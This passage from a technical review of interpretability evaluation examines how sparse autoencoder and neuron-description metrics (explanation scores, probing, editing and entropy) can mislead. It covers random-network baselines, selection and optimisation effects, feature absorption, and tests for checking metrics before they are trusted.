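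A random network may create sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues found that a random network made word vectors easier to reconstruct sparsely, but they leave open which effect matters more in real transformers. Created sparsity alone probably wouldn't produce high explanation scores, because a description of the text can predict a latent's activity only if that activity depends on the text.

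The result may also apply only to language. Heap and colleagues point to a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. A rare word such as "serendipitous" is sparse in the input and already has a meaning. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, isn't necessarily rare and depends on the positions of several pieces, so an SAE is less likely to find it in a random network.

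### Good reconstruction, few true directions

Even in a trained model, a latent may not correspond to a direction that the model uses. This is hard to check because nobody knows the true directions, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from known directions in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of SAE on this data, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time to match the data.

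They used cosine similarity to compare each true direction with the closest latent. They also measured explained variance, the share of the data's variation that the SAE reproduces.

When all directions were equally common, three of the SAEs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. Only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. The fourth SAE, TopK, found 99.9% of the directions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to its stricter rule, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every data point. BatchTopK applies its limit to a whole batch of data points.

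In a more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the directions and the other three found 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

The uneven frequencies explain much of the mismatch between the two measures. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity. An SAE that found only those directions could explain roughly half the variance, and its other latents could approximate part of the rest without matching any true direction.

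In these data, each direction was active independently of the others, whereas concepts in language occur together. Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. A TopK SAE and a JumpReLU SAE both explained about 89% of the variance, but the average similarity between a true direction and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.50 for JumpReLU. Explained variance therefore can't show which SAE found more of the true directions, even when such directions exist.

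### SAEs with random parts

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that could learn only in part. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. They used three baselines:

- In the Frozen Decoder, the directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
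- In the Frozen Encoder, the input pattern that each latent detects stays random. The SAE learns only the activation threshold and the decoder.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

If a metric measured what an SAE had learned, these baselines should score much lower on it than an ordinary SAE. According to the paper's abstract, they match the ordinary SAE, scoring 0.87 to its 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 to 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 to 0.72 for editing.

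The interpretability score is GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on a detection test. For probing, the evaluator picks the latent whose activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trains a simple classifier on it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

The editing test, RAVEL, tries to change one fact in a model's answers without changing others. For example, it replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

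The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The headline figures come from different baselines. The Frozen Decoder scored 0.69 on probing, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.73 on editing. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The Frozen Decoder does much worse on editing, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder's probing score beats guessing by only about 70% as much as the trained SAE's does.

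The Frozen Decoder isn't entirely random either. For the main results, Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the directions contain some information about the model.

The interpretability result is less surprising than it looks, because a detection score depends on when a latent is active. The encoder determines that, and it was trained in both decoder baselines. The Frozen Encoder is the more relevant comparison, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, so the score does seem to drop without a learned encoder. Still, 30% is a striking share for latents with random input patterns. Korznikov and colleagues found that some had descriptions as abstract as those of ordinary latents.

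The editing results have a different weakness. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it never changes the intended fact and leaves every other fact alone. On layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a baseline that comes close to them is matching SAEs that hardly work as editing tools. One Frozen Decoder on Llama had zero explained variance but still scored 0.485.

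The word "match" is also too strong for many of the comparisons. In one-sided tests, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds per SAE, the non-significant results don't establish that the scores are equal.

The probing result is the strongest part of the paper. Korznikov and colleagues argue that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the test uses whichever latent correlates best. A probing accuracy of 0.70 is therefore weak evidence that the SAE isolated the concept.

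A defender of SAEs could reply that latents represent concepts in groups. Korznikov and colleagues also probed with the five best latents instead of one. The trained BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 scored 0.849 and the best baseline 0.797, a larger gap than with one latent. Korznikov and colleagues call the trained SAE's advantage marginal and take it as evidence against the reply, but the wider gap gives the reply some support.

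These baselines also differ from Heap and colleagues' random networks because the language model is fully trained, so even a random encoder receives activations that contain learned information. The results give reason to doubt that training the SAE added much to its scores, but they are not evidence about whether the language model learned the concepts.

### How much can an SAE learn within a cosine limit of 0.8?

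The Soft-Frozen Decoder comes closest to the trained SAE overall, so it matters how random its directions really are. Let d₀ be the starting direction of a latent. At a cosine similarity of exactly 0.8, its new direction is

d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 u,

where u can be any direction at right angles to d₀. The angle between d and d₀ is about 37 degrees.

In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so a latent's starting direction is almost unrelated to any given concept. Training within the limit can raise its similarity to the concept's direction to about 0.6, which isn't an exact match but is enough for the latent to capture much of the concept.

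Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 latents closely matching a given direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This supports their claim that the SAE can't represent arbitrary concepts precisely, but it doesn't show that the directions are nearly random, because a similarity of 0.6 would be almost 30 standard deviations above chance.

They also tried stricter limits. At a limit of 0.95, a latent can still reach a similarity of about 0.3 with a concept. The editing score fell only slightly, from 0.728 to 0.681. When they drew decoder directions in the same way but froze them completely, it fell to 0.562. Much of the editing performance therefore seems to come from the small movement that the limit allows. On probing, however, the completely frozen decoder scored 0.669, slightly more than the Soft-Frozen Decoder at any limit.

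Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit because an ordinary SAE also stays close to its starting point early in training. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved. After 10%, similarities to the starting directions were concentrated near 0.8. The researchers suggest that SAEs make most of their progress through small adjustments to random directions. But if so, an SAE that stays close to its starting point may still have learned a lot.

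### A new lens can raise the score of a random matrix

A change in the measuring method can also raise the scores of real and random components together. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, studied two ways of turning a model's internal vectors into words. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix directly and lists the tokens with the highest values. The tuned lens first converts the vector into the form the output matrix takes as input, using a transformation learned separately for each layer.

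They used both lenses to read directions in the weight matrices of a small Pythia model. They scored each list of tokens by the average similarity between the tokens' embeddings, a measure close to the internal cohesion that Ternovtsii and Bilak calculated for experts. As a null baseline, they shuffled the entries of each matrix, which keeps the numbers but destroys their arrangement.

For one set of directions from the attention layers, the average score rose 66%, from 0.0745 with the logit lens to 0.1240 with the tuned lens. The score for shuffled matrices rose 67%, from 0.0698 to 0.1164, so the increase alone isn't evidence of an improvement. Shuffled matrices scored far higher with the tuned lens than real ones did with the logit lens.

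The learned transformation probably steers many different vectors towards related tokens, whatever they contain. The useful measure is the gap between real and shuffled matrices, which grew only from 0.005 to 0.008. In Belrose and colleagues' table, the gap was larger with the tuned lens for five of the eight kinds of direction and smaller for three, although they write that it was consistently larger. An evaluator who switches lenses, or changes any other step that turns a component into words, therefore needs to measure the null baseline again.

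### Equal averages, different latents

Two sets of components can have the same average score and still be very different, because an average can hide a high-scoring minority. Belrose and colleagues found that most individual directions from the attention layers were no more coherent than those from shuffled matrices, but a minority scored much higher.

Heap and colleagues similarly argue that the average explanation score doesn't show that an SAE finds more in a trained model than in a random one. They don't claim that it finds nothing more. Fuzzing alone can't identify individual latents that score higher than every latent from a random network, because one of those, the ampersand latent, already has a perfect score.

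The scores may separate trained latents from random ones better when the latents compared have similar entropy. Of the 48 printed latents from the three random versions of Pythia-6.9B, only two have an entropy above 0.3, and their AUROCs are 0.62 and 0.66. Nine of the 16 trained latents have an entropy above 0.3, and their AUROCs average 0.80. A random network seems to produce few latents that respond to many tokens, and a short description doesn't fit those few well.

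Two latents are a very small baseline, so this comparison would have to be repeated on all the latents that Heap and colleagues scored. The comparison would also miss any learned latent that responds to a single word in a particular context. Such a latent has entropy as low as the "vegetables" latent, so an evaluator would have to test whether it stays inactive when the same word appears in other contexts.

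## What happens when a metric is selected on or trained on?

Researchers can optimize for a metric weakly or strongly. A researcher who prints the ten best-scoring latents in a paper shows readers an unrepresentative sample but doesn't change the latents. Choosing an explainer or an architecture by its score has a wider effect, because other people then use the descriptions or components it produces. Training on the score changes the components themselves. Stronger optimization searches more possibilities for a high score, including many that nobody considered when they checked the metric.

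### Printing the top 1%

Let M be the proxy metric and G the target property, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, and let r be their correlation. If the two are jointly normal, then

G = rM + √(1 − r²) ε,

where ε is noise that is independent of M and averages zero. If someone selects components on M alone, the selected components' average G is therefore r times their average M. When they keep the share q with the highest scores, the average M is φ(c)/q, where c is the cutoff and φ is the normal density. For the top 1%, c is 2.33 and the average M is 2.67.

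In Ternovtsii and Bilak's data, low vocabulary entropy correlated with the LLM judges' ratings at between 0.13 and 0.35, depending on the judge. If they had showcased only the 20 or so experts with the lowest entropy (1% of their 2,041), then at r = 0.35 their ratings would average 0.93 standard deviations above the mean, and about three of the 20 would still be rated below average. At r = 0.13, their ratings would average only 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, and about seven would be rated below average.

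Low reliability reduces the gain further. When van der Ben and colleagues redrew the examples for detection tests on Apertus, the scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.07. Even if the repeatable part of the score correlated perfectly with the target, the correlation r between score and target would be √0.07, or 0.26, and the top 1% by score would average 0.71 standard deviations above the mean on the target. Their detection scores would average 0.19 standard deviations above the mean on a new draw of examples, compared with 2.67 on the draw used to select them.

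A judge's rating is also a proxy for true coherence. Even if the two correlate at 0.8, the correlation between low entropy and true coherence could be anywhere from −0.28 to 0.84, as calculated earlier. The average true coherence of the 20 showcased experts could therefore be anywhere from 0.75 standard deviations below the mean to 2.24 above it.

### Correlations that hide what happens at the top

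The calculation can go badly wrong when the scores aren't normally distributed. For example, in a set of 10,000 latents with r = 0.35, replacing 100 with latents of average quality that the metric scores four standard deviations above the mean lowers the overall correlation only slightly, to 0.32. But those 100 latents now make up the top 1% by score, so the expected target for the top 1% falls from 0.93 to about zero. Experts whose entropy looks low only because they received few tokens could have this effect.

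A metric with a weak overall correlation can still be good at finding exceptional components. Suppose the metric is uncorrelated with the target among 9,900 latents, but the other 100 score four standard deviations above the rest on both. The overall correlation is only 0.14, so the normal formula predicts that the top 1% by metric score will average about 0.4 on the target, but they average 3.7.

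Many metrics also have a maximum. If 5% of latents get a perfect detection score, a researcher who wants to print only the top 1% can't use the metric to choose among them. With a correlation of r = 0.35 between metric and target and otherwise normal data, a random choice among the tied latents would average 0.72 standard deviations above the mean on the target, instead of the 0.93 expected without ties.

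### Explainers that compete for a score

An explainer can also write many descriptions of the same component and keep the one with the highest score. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this for all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each description by simulation, using 20 texts that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. For the judge, they fine-tuned a smaller, cheaper model than usual to predict activations.

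Selecting descriptions by score clearly helped in one of their examples, a neuron that responds to word fragments such as "ab" in "stab" and "LAB". One of five candidate descriptions listed these fragments and scored 0.86, while another, about terms related to technical information, scored 0.01. McCann argues that selection by score pushes explainers towards generic labels, but in this example the generic descriptions scored lower than the specific one.

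Choi and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the highest-scoring of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. For each neuron in their database, they used the best of 25 descriptions from this new explainer. The original explainer would need about 150 attempts per neuron to match the score that the fine-tuned one reaches with 50.

For 100 neurons, the fine-tuned judge gave the automated descriptions an average score of 0.61 and a human expert's descriptions 0.55. Because that judge had learned from descriptions by a similar explainer, a second comparison used Llama 3.1 70B without fine-tuning it for the task. The averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The automated descriptions scored about 11% higher than the human ones with the first judge and 12% higher with the second, so the fine-tuned judge's familiarity with the explainer's style probably doesn't explain the difference.

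The human expert could also see the fine-tuned judge's scores and revise descriptions to raise them, but tried only about three descriptions per neuron, compared with the explainer's 25. If scores for one neuron were independent and normally distributed, the best of 25 would average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three only 0.85. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the explainer writes better descriptions per attempt.

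Choi and colleagues selected the highest-scoring descriptions on one set of texts and compared them with human descriptions on another. On 100 neurons, the automated descriptions scored only 0.04 lower on the new texts, so they had not overfitted much to particular examples. But new texts of the same kind can't reveal a weakness in the test itself, so an over-broad description such as "the word stop" could still score highest. When Choi and colleagues used the descriptions in practice, they found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and concluded that they needed a score for precision.

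Training could also lead the explainer and the judge to use phrases in a shared way that people wouldn't understand. The judge's second round of training used the descriptions that its first version had ranked highest, and the explainer then learned from the descriptions that the new judge ranked highest. If the judge had learned that a certain phrase tends to go with activity on punctuation, the explainer could learn to use that phrase even if no human would understand it that way. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may learn patterns people can't interpret. Having people predict activations from the descriptions would test this directly.

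### Softmax Linear Units

When researchers choose an architecture by its average score, random errors matter less because they partly cancel across components, but systematic errors don't. If a metric favours neurons that each respond to one word, it will favour any architecture that produces more of them.

An early example comes from the AI company Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in the feed-forward blocks with

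SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x),

where softmax turns the neurons' values into positive weights that sum to 1. Large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A signal spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. The network therefore has a reason to represent a concept with one neuron.

To measure the effect, some of the authors looked at text snippets, typically 20, on which a neuron was strongly active. They did not know which model the neuron came from. After a minute or two, they marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model it rose from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons rated per model, that increase is only about one standard error.

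SoLU alone worsened predictions as much as shrinking the model by 30 to 50% would. Adding a LayerNorm step, which rescales each token's activations to a standard size, restored performance. But SoLU shrinks signals that many neurons share, and LayerNorm enlarges them again. The raters looked at neurons before this step, while later layers receive the rescaled values.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that some features were hidden in this way. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, the weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. He sorted them informally and without blinding, but the difference was large.

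The metric covered only strong activations, and SoLU makes strong activations dominate. The score could therefore rise even if the neurons were no more monosemantic across their whole range of activations. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues wrote that the metric is probably a poor guide for experiments with architectures.

Some of the improvement in interpretability was real. "Softmax Linear Units" describes a neuron in a one-layer SoLU model that is active on base64, a way of encoding data as text. The weights directly show that this neuron makes random-looking mixed-case strings more likely in the output and common English words less likely. The team still considered SoLU a net gain, because they had previously understood almost nothing about first-layer neurons in any model.

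### Sparse architectures and unequal comparisons

Later architectures limit how many neurons can be active, and a fair comparison has to consider how much this hurts the model's performance. Takahashi and colleagues presented their TopK models as more specialised partly because of their low token entropy. But their largest sparse model had a perplexity of 11.63, compared with 9.33 for the ordinary model of the same size. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 64% to 33%, although Takahashi and colleagues describe the benchmark differences as just a few points.

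A model that predicts less well may also have simpler neurons. Heap and colleagues tested networks with random weights, which had low token entropy because they had learned nothing beyond token identity. To separate specialisation from poor performance, an evaluator should compare models with similar perplexity. A reasonable comparison for the large sparse model would be the ordinary model half its width, which had a perplexity of 11.76.

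Width can distort a comparison too. In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) designed an SAE made of many experts and reported that it got better explanation scores than three other types of SAE. They gave each SAE the same computing budget, so two of the competitors had only 768 latents while theirs had 24,576, which may have raised its scores. The third competitor also had 24,576 latents and still scored lower, so width can't explain that difference.

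Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) included separate controls for performance and width in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained small five-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each layer of their main model, only eight of 8,192 neurons can be active on any token. GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons based on their strongest activations. It then took a detection test that used, for each neuron, ten texts that activated the neuron and ten that did not.

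| Model | Neurons per layer | Detection accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Dense, predicts as well as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, as wide as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Sparse, eight neurons active per layer | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

Guessing scores 0.5, so the sparse model's margin over guessing is 3.5 times that of the dense model that predicts equally well. The neurons were sampled at random, so the gap can't come from showing only the best ones. Korznikov and colleagues also say they chose this model for its strong sparsity and low share of dead neurons, not for its score. However, the sparse model needs eight times as many neurons per layer to predict as well as the dense model.

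### Clearer concepts or simpler neurons?

The detection scores could mean that the sparse model's neurons represent clearer concepts, or only that they respond to fewer words, which would also make them easy to describe. On average, a neuron in this model is active on only 0.1% of tokens.

Korznikov and colleagues provide some evidence for clearer concepts. They inspected 20 random neurons and found a recognisable concept for each. One responds to the moral at the end of a story, which isn't a single word, although children's stories often introduce the moral with a stock phrase. Another seems to represent hunger. When they made its value strongly negative after a prompt about a hungry boy looking for something, "eat" became much less likely as the next word and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

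The researchers also found that 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the model's probability for "eat". For 14 of 15 other prompts, they reached the same level with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12. The circuits are small partly because the architecture allows no more than 40 neurons across the five layers to be active on any one token. The search also selected neurons by their effect on the same probability that the researchers then reported as their metric.

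An untrained version of the sparse model would be the most informative control. Its neurons might well get high detection scores, as the latents from Heap and colleagues' random networks did. If they scored 0.8, most of the sparse model's advantage would come from the limit on activity rather than from training.

Another control is a lookup table that predicts each neuron's activity from the current token alone. If the table predicts the sparse neurons much better than the dense ones, the sparse neurons are simpler. Evaluators could then test each description on texts where the neuron's usual trigger word appears but the neuron stays inactive. A description that still predicts the neuron's activity accurately has captured something about the context.

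Dense neurons may also score badly because the explainer is shown only their strongest activations, while the test includes weaker ones. To test this, an evaluator could count a dense neuron as active only on its top 0.1% of tokens. If its score then rose to about 0.87, the sparse model's advantage would come from having no weak activations. That would still be a real difference, because the sparse model sets those values to zero and, unlike with SoLU, no later step can restore them. But the information might move to the attention layers instead, where the limit doesn't apply.

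Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense block with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse blocks. Its error was about 8%, so the two blocks compute nearly the same function. Comparing their scores would show how much the scores depend on the way a block divides its work among neurons.

### Why sparsity makes a latent skip words

Researchers train SAEs directly on a proxy. They want each latent to represent one concept, but the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows how an SAE can score better on this objective by making a latent less faithful to its concept.

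Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as a direction s and the word "short" as a direction h. Since "short" starts with S, its activation is s + h. The most readable SAE would have one latent for s and one for h, and both would be active on "short". But the SAE can also reconstruct the activation perfectly by changing the second latent's direction to s + h and switching the first latent off whenever the word is "short".

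| | Latents active on "short" | Latents active on another S word | Total for 5 uses of "short" and 20 other S words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable solution | 2 | 1 | 30 |
| Absorbed solution | 1 | 1 | 25 |

The absorbed solution uses fewer latents, so the sparsity penalty favours it. Many SAEs penalise the sum of the activations instead of the number of active latents, but the result is similar. If s and h are at right angles and every direction has length 1, the penalty on "short" is 2 for the readable solution and √2, about 1.41, for the absorbed one. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. In an artificial dataset with four concepts, their SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only together with another, the SAE learned an absorbed solution.

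The same pattern occurred in Gemma 2 2B. One latent appeared to represent "starts with S", but it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. Ablating the "short" latent severely harmed the model's ability to name the word's first letter. The ablation no longer had a significant effect once the "starts with S" direction was removed from that latent, so the "short" latent was carrying the information about the first letter.

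Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. First-letter latents tended to have high precision but low recall in SAEs with few active latents per token, and low precision but high recall in SAEs with many. The best balance was at about 25 to 50 active latents per token in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, though it varied by letter. Making an SAE sparser than this improves the proxy metric but makes the latents worse at detecting first letters.

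An ordinary explanation score would hardly reveal that a latent skips some of the words its description covers. A detection test takes its active texts from those where the latent is active, so the skipped words don't appear there. They could appear among the inactive texts, but a random text seldom contains any particular word. The description "words starting with S" can therefore score high even though the latent misses the cases that someone using it as a detector would need it to catch.

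### Changing what the SAE has to reconstruct

Matryoshka SAEs (Bussmann et al., 2025) reduce the training advantage of absorption. They nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and each smaller dictionary has to reconstruct the activations on its own. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". On "short", its squared error is 2 if the "starts with S" latent is inactive, because it then reconstructs nothing, but only 1 if the latent is active. Training therefore favors keeping the latent active on every S word.

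This can distort the latent for "starts with S" in a different way. The smallest dictionary has no latent for "short", so including a little of h in the "starts with S" latent can reduce the error. If one in five words starting with S is "short" and the latent is equally strong on all of them, the best direction for the smallest dictionary is s + 0.2h. The larger dictionaries reduce this effect, but the latent may no longer represent only the first letter.

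*Sparse Transformer* offers a broader test, because the researchers know which directions the model's neurons add to its output. Korznikov and colleagues trained several kinds of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, with exactly as many latents as there were neurons. For every kind, the average cosine similarity between a neuron's direction and the closest latent was between 0.37 and 0.47, where random directions would get slightly over 0.2 and a perfect match would get 1. The test didn't measure absorption, so Matryoshka SAEs may still reduce it, but they didn't solve the more general problem of recovering the model's own components.

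Transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a block's output from its input, did much better. The standard transcoder reached a similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for the standard SAE, and transcoders scored at least 1.5 times as high in all the other versions tested. Korznikov and colleagues think this is because a transcoder has to reproduce the computation and can't rely on a convenient description of the result. If so, training on a proxy closer to the target may help more than adding corrections to a distant one.

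### Training on a judge's rating or on entropy

Researchers have trained on sparsity as a proxy and then checked the result with an independent measure. The prediction that training on vocabulary entropy or a judge's rating would fail in a similar way is an inference.

An entropy penalty would reward a router for assigning tokens by identity, which even a random hash can do. Rewarding a judge's ratings of top-ten lists could produce an expert whose list contains ten closely related rare words but whose other traffic is a mixture of unrelated text. The main training objective would limit both effects, because sending tokens to unsuitable experts makes the model's predictions worse. But if several ways of dividing the tokens allow equally good predictions, that objective would not stop training from favoring the one the judge rates highest.

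A direct experiment would train otherwise identical models with different weights on the penalty or reward. Researchers would then measure each model's perplexity, its score on the trained metric and its score on an independent measure that the training doesn't reward, such as how well a description predicts the effect of changing an expert's output. A small weight might improve both scores, as moderate sparsity seems to do for first-letter latents. The weight at which the independent score starts to fall while the trained one keeps rising would show how strongly the metric can be optimised before it becomes misleading.

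## How can a metric be tested before it is trusted?

Evaluators can test a metric on cases where they know which answer should score higher. In the simplest test, they keep the component fixed and make its description worse. If the score hardly falls, the metric can't detect that kind of error.

### Removing and adding labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem using a neuron that is active on pictures of dogs and cats. "Pet" is a better description of this neuron than "animal", which has perfect recall because it covers every active picture, or "dog", which has perfect precision because every picture of a dog activates the neuron.

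They turn this into two tests. The evaluator starts with labels that mark which inputs contain the described concept. The missing labels test removes a random half of the positive labels to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, to imitate a description that is too broad. After the metric is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its score should fall by more than 0.001 in both tests. A metric passes if this happens for over 90% of neurons.

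Suppose a latent is active on 100 of 100,000 texts, and the correct description fits exactly those 100. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

| Score | Correct description, fits 100 texts | Half the labels missing, fits 50 | Labels doubled, fits 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
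| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Balanced accuracy falls by only 0.0005 when the description covers twice as many texts as it should, because the 100 extra texts are a tiny share of the 99,900 inactive ones. The usual detection score is a balanced accuracy, so it has this weakness too.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics on vision and language models, and only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, Jaccard similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. In the extra labels test, balanced accuracy fell for only 54% of real neurons on average, and AUROC, which Heap and colleagues used, fell for 59%. Correlation passed with randomly chosen inputs but failed when half the inputs came from the strongest activations, as they often do in simulation scoring. Most failures came from rare concepts. For simulated neurons active on more than 10%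 of inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra labels test, but SAE latents are usually active on far fewer inputs.

An evaluator can't simply convert a balanced score into precision. If a share π of all texts activates the latent, and the description fits a share r of active texts and f of inactive ones, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Suppose a latent's description fits every active text and none of 100 random inactive ones. At 95% confidence, the description could still fit as many as 3% of all inactive texts. If the latent is active on one text in 1,000, the description's precision (the share of the texts it fits that are active) could then be anywhere from about 3% to 100%.

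A good metric has to pass both tests, but passing them is not enough. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each metric matched neurons to their known functions, using cases such as the final layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1. F1 scored 0.81, barely more than precision at 0.80, although precision fails the missing labels test. A metric that fails a test can therefore still be useful for choosing among clearly different concepts.

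### Four scores instead of one

A low score shows that a description fits badly, but not why. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, try to separate the causes with four scores:

- Clarity is high if texts that a language model writes from the description activate the component more than random natural texts do.
- Responsiveness is high if natural texts that contain the concept, according to a judge, activate the component more than those that don't.
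- Purity uses the same ratings but falls when texts without the concept cause strong activations.
- Faithfulness measures whether changing the component's activation makes the model write about the concept.

To measure faithfulness, the evaluator multiplies the component's activation by several factors and has the model continue some texts with each factor. The score is (R − R₀)/(1 − R₀), where R is the highest share of continuations containing the concept for any factor, and R₀ is the share when the component is switched off. If R is below R₀, the score is zero.

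One component was active on the idiom "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, and only clarity was low, presumably because a model writing about belts rarely uses the idiom. This is the same mistake as describing the "don't stop" latent as "the word stop", and it showed up in the generated texts but not in the rated natural texts. Another component's description captured its main concept, but purity was low because the component also responded to other things, which suggests that it is polysemantic.

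The scores can also help explain a trend. When Puri and colleagues compared an SAE of about 16,000 latents with one of about 65,000, clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46, but purity only from 0.69 to 0.66. The larger SAE's latents were about as pure, so the main difficulty was probably describing them precisely enough.

Puri and colleagues also examined the neuron descriptions that Choi and colleagues had selected by simulation score. The 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than average, and worse purity. Descriptions from Puri and colleagues' own explainer had much higher responsiveness and purity, with slightly lower clarity. But Puri and colleagues had used FADE to improve that explainer's prompts, so the comparison favours its descriptions, just as simulation scores favour those of Choi and colleagues.

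The scores have weaknesses too. Clarity, like other tests on generated texts, favours narrow descriptions. Faithfulness uses the best of several factors, so random variation tends to raise it. It is also poorly suited to components that suppress a concept, as Puri and colleagues acknowledge.

### An audit of SAE benchmarks

Other metrics give one score to a whole SAE, and researchers use them to decide which architectures to develop. Chanin (2026) audited six evaluations from SAEBench, the standard collection, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Two are versions of probing. The standard version uses five datasets, while a newer one, sae-probes, uses 113 and chooses the classifier's settings by cross-validation. The audit also covered the RAVEL editing test and automated interpretation, a detection test.

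The last two evaluations switch off latents and measure what happens to a classifier:

- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier for each of several categories, such as professions. It switches off the N latents that most harm one classifier and measures how much more that classifier suffers than the others.
- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, for example data in which all doctors are men. It switches off the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

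Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the scores of two SAEs evaluated once each must differ by about 2.78 × √2 × s, or 3.93s, for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. The factor 2.78 accounts for estimating s from only five runs.

Chanin scored four deliberately different SAEs repeatedly during training. The last column of the table is the spread between their scores divided by how much each SAE's score fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next.

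| Evaluation | Average of five runs | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference | Spread between SAEs / fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 5.4 to 6.6, depending on the number of latents |
| Standard probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 4.2 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 1.8 |
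| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 3.5 to 3.9 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 | 3.0 to 3.9 |

Automated interpretation repeats well here because it averages over 1,000 latents, whose individual scores can still change from draw to draw.

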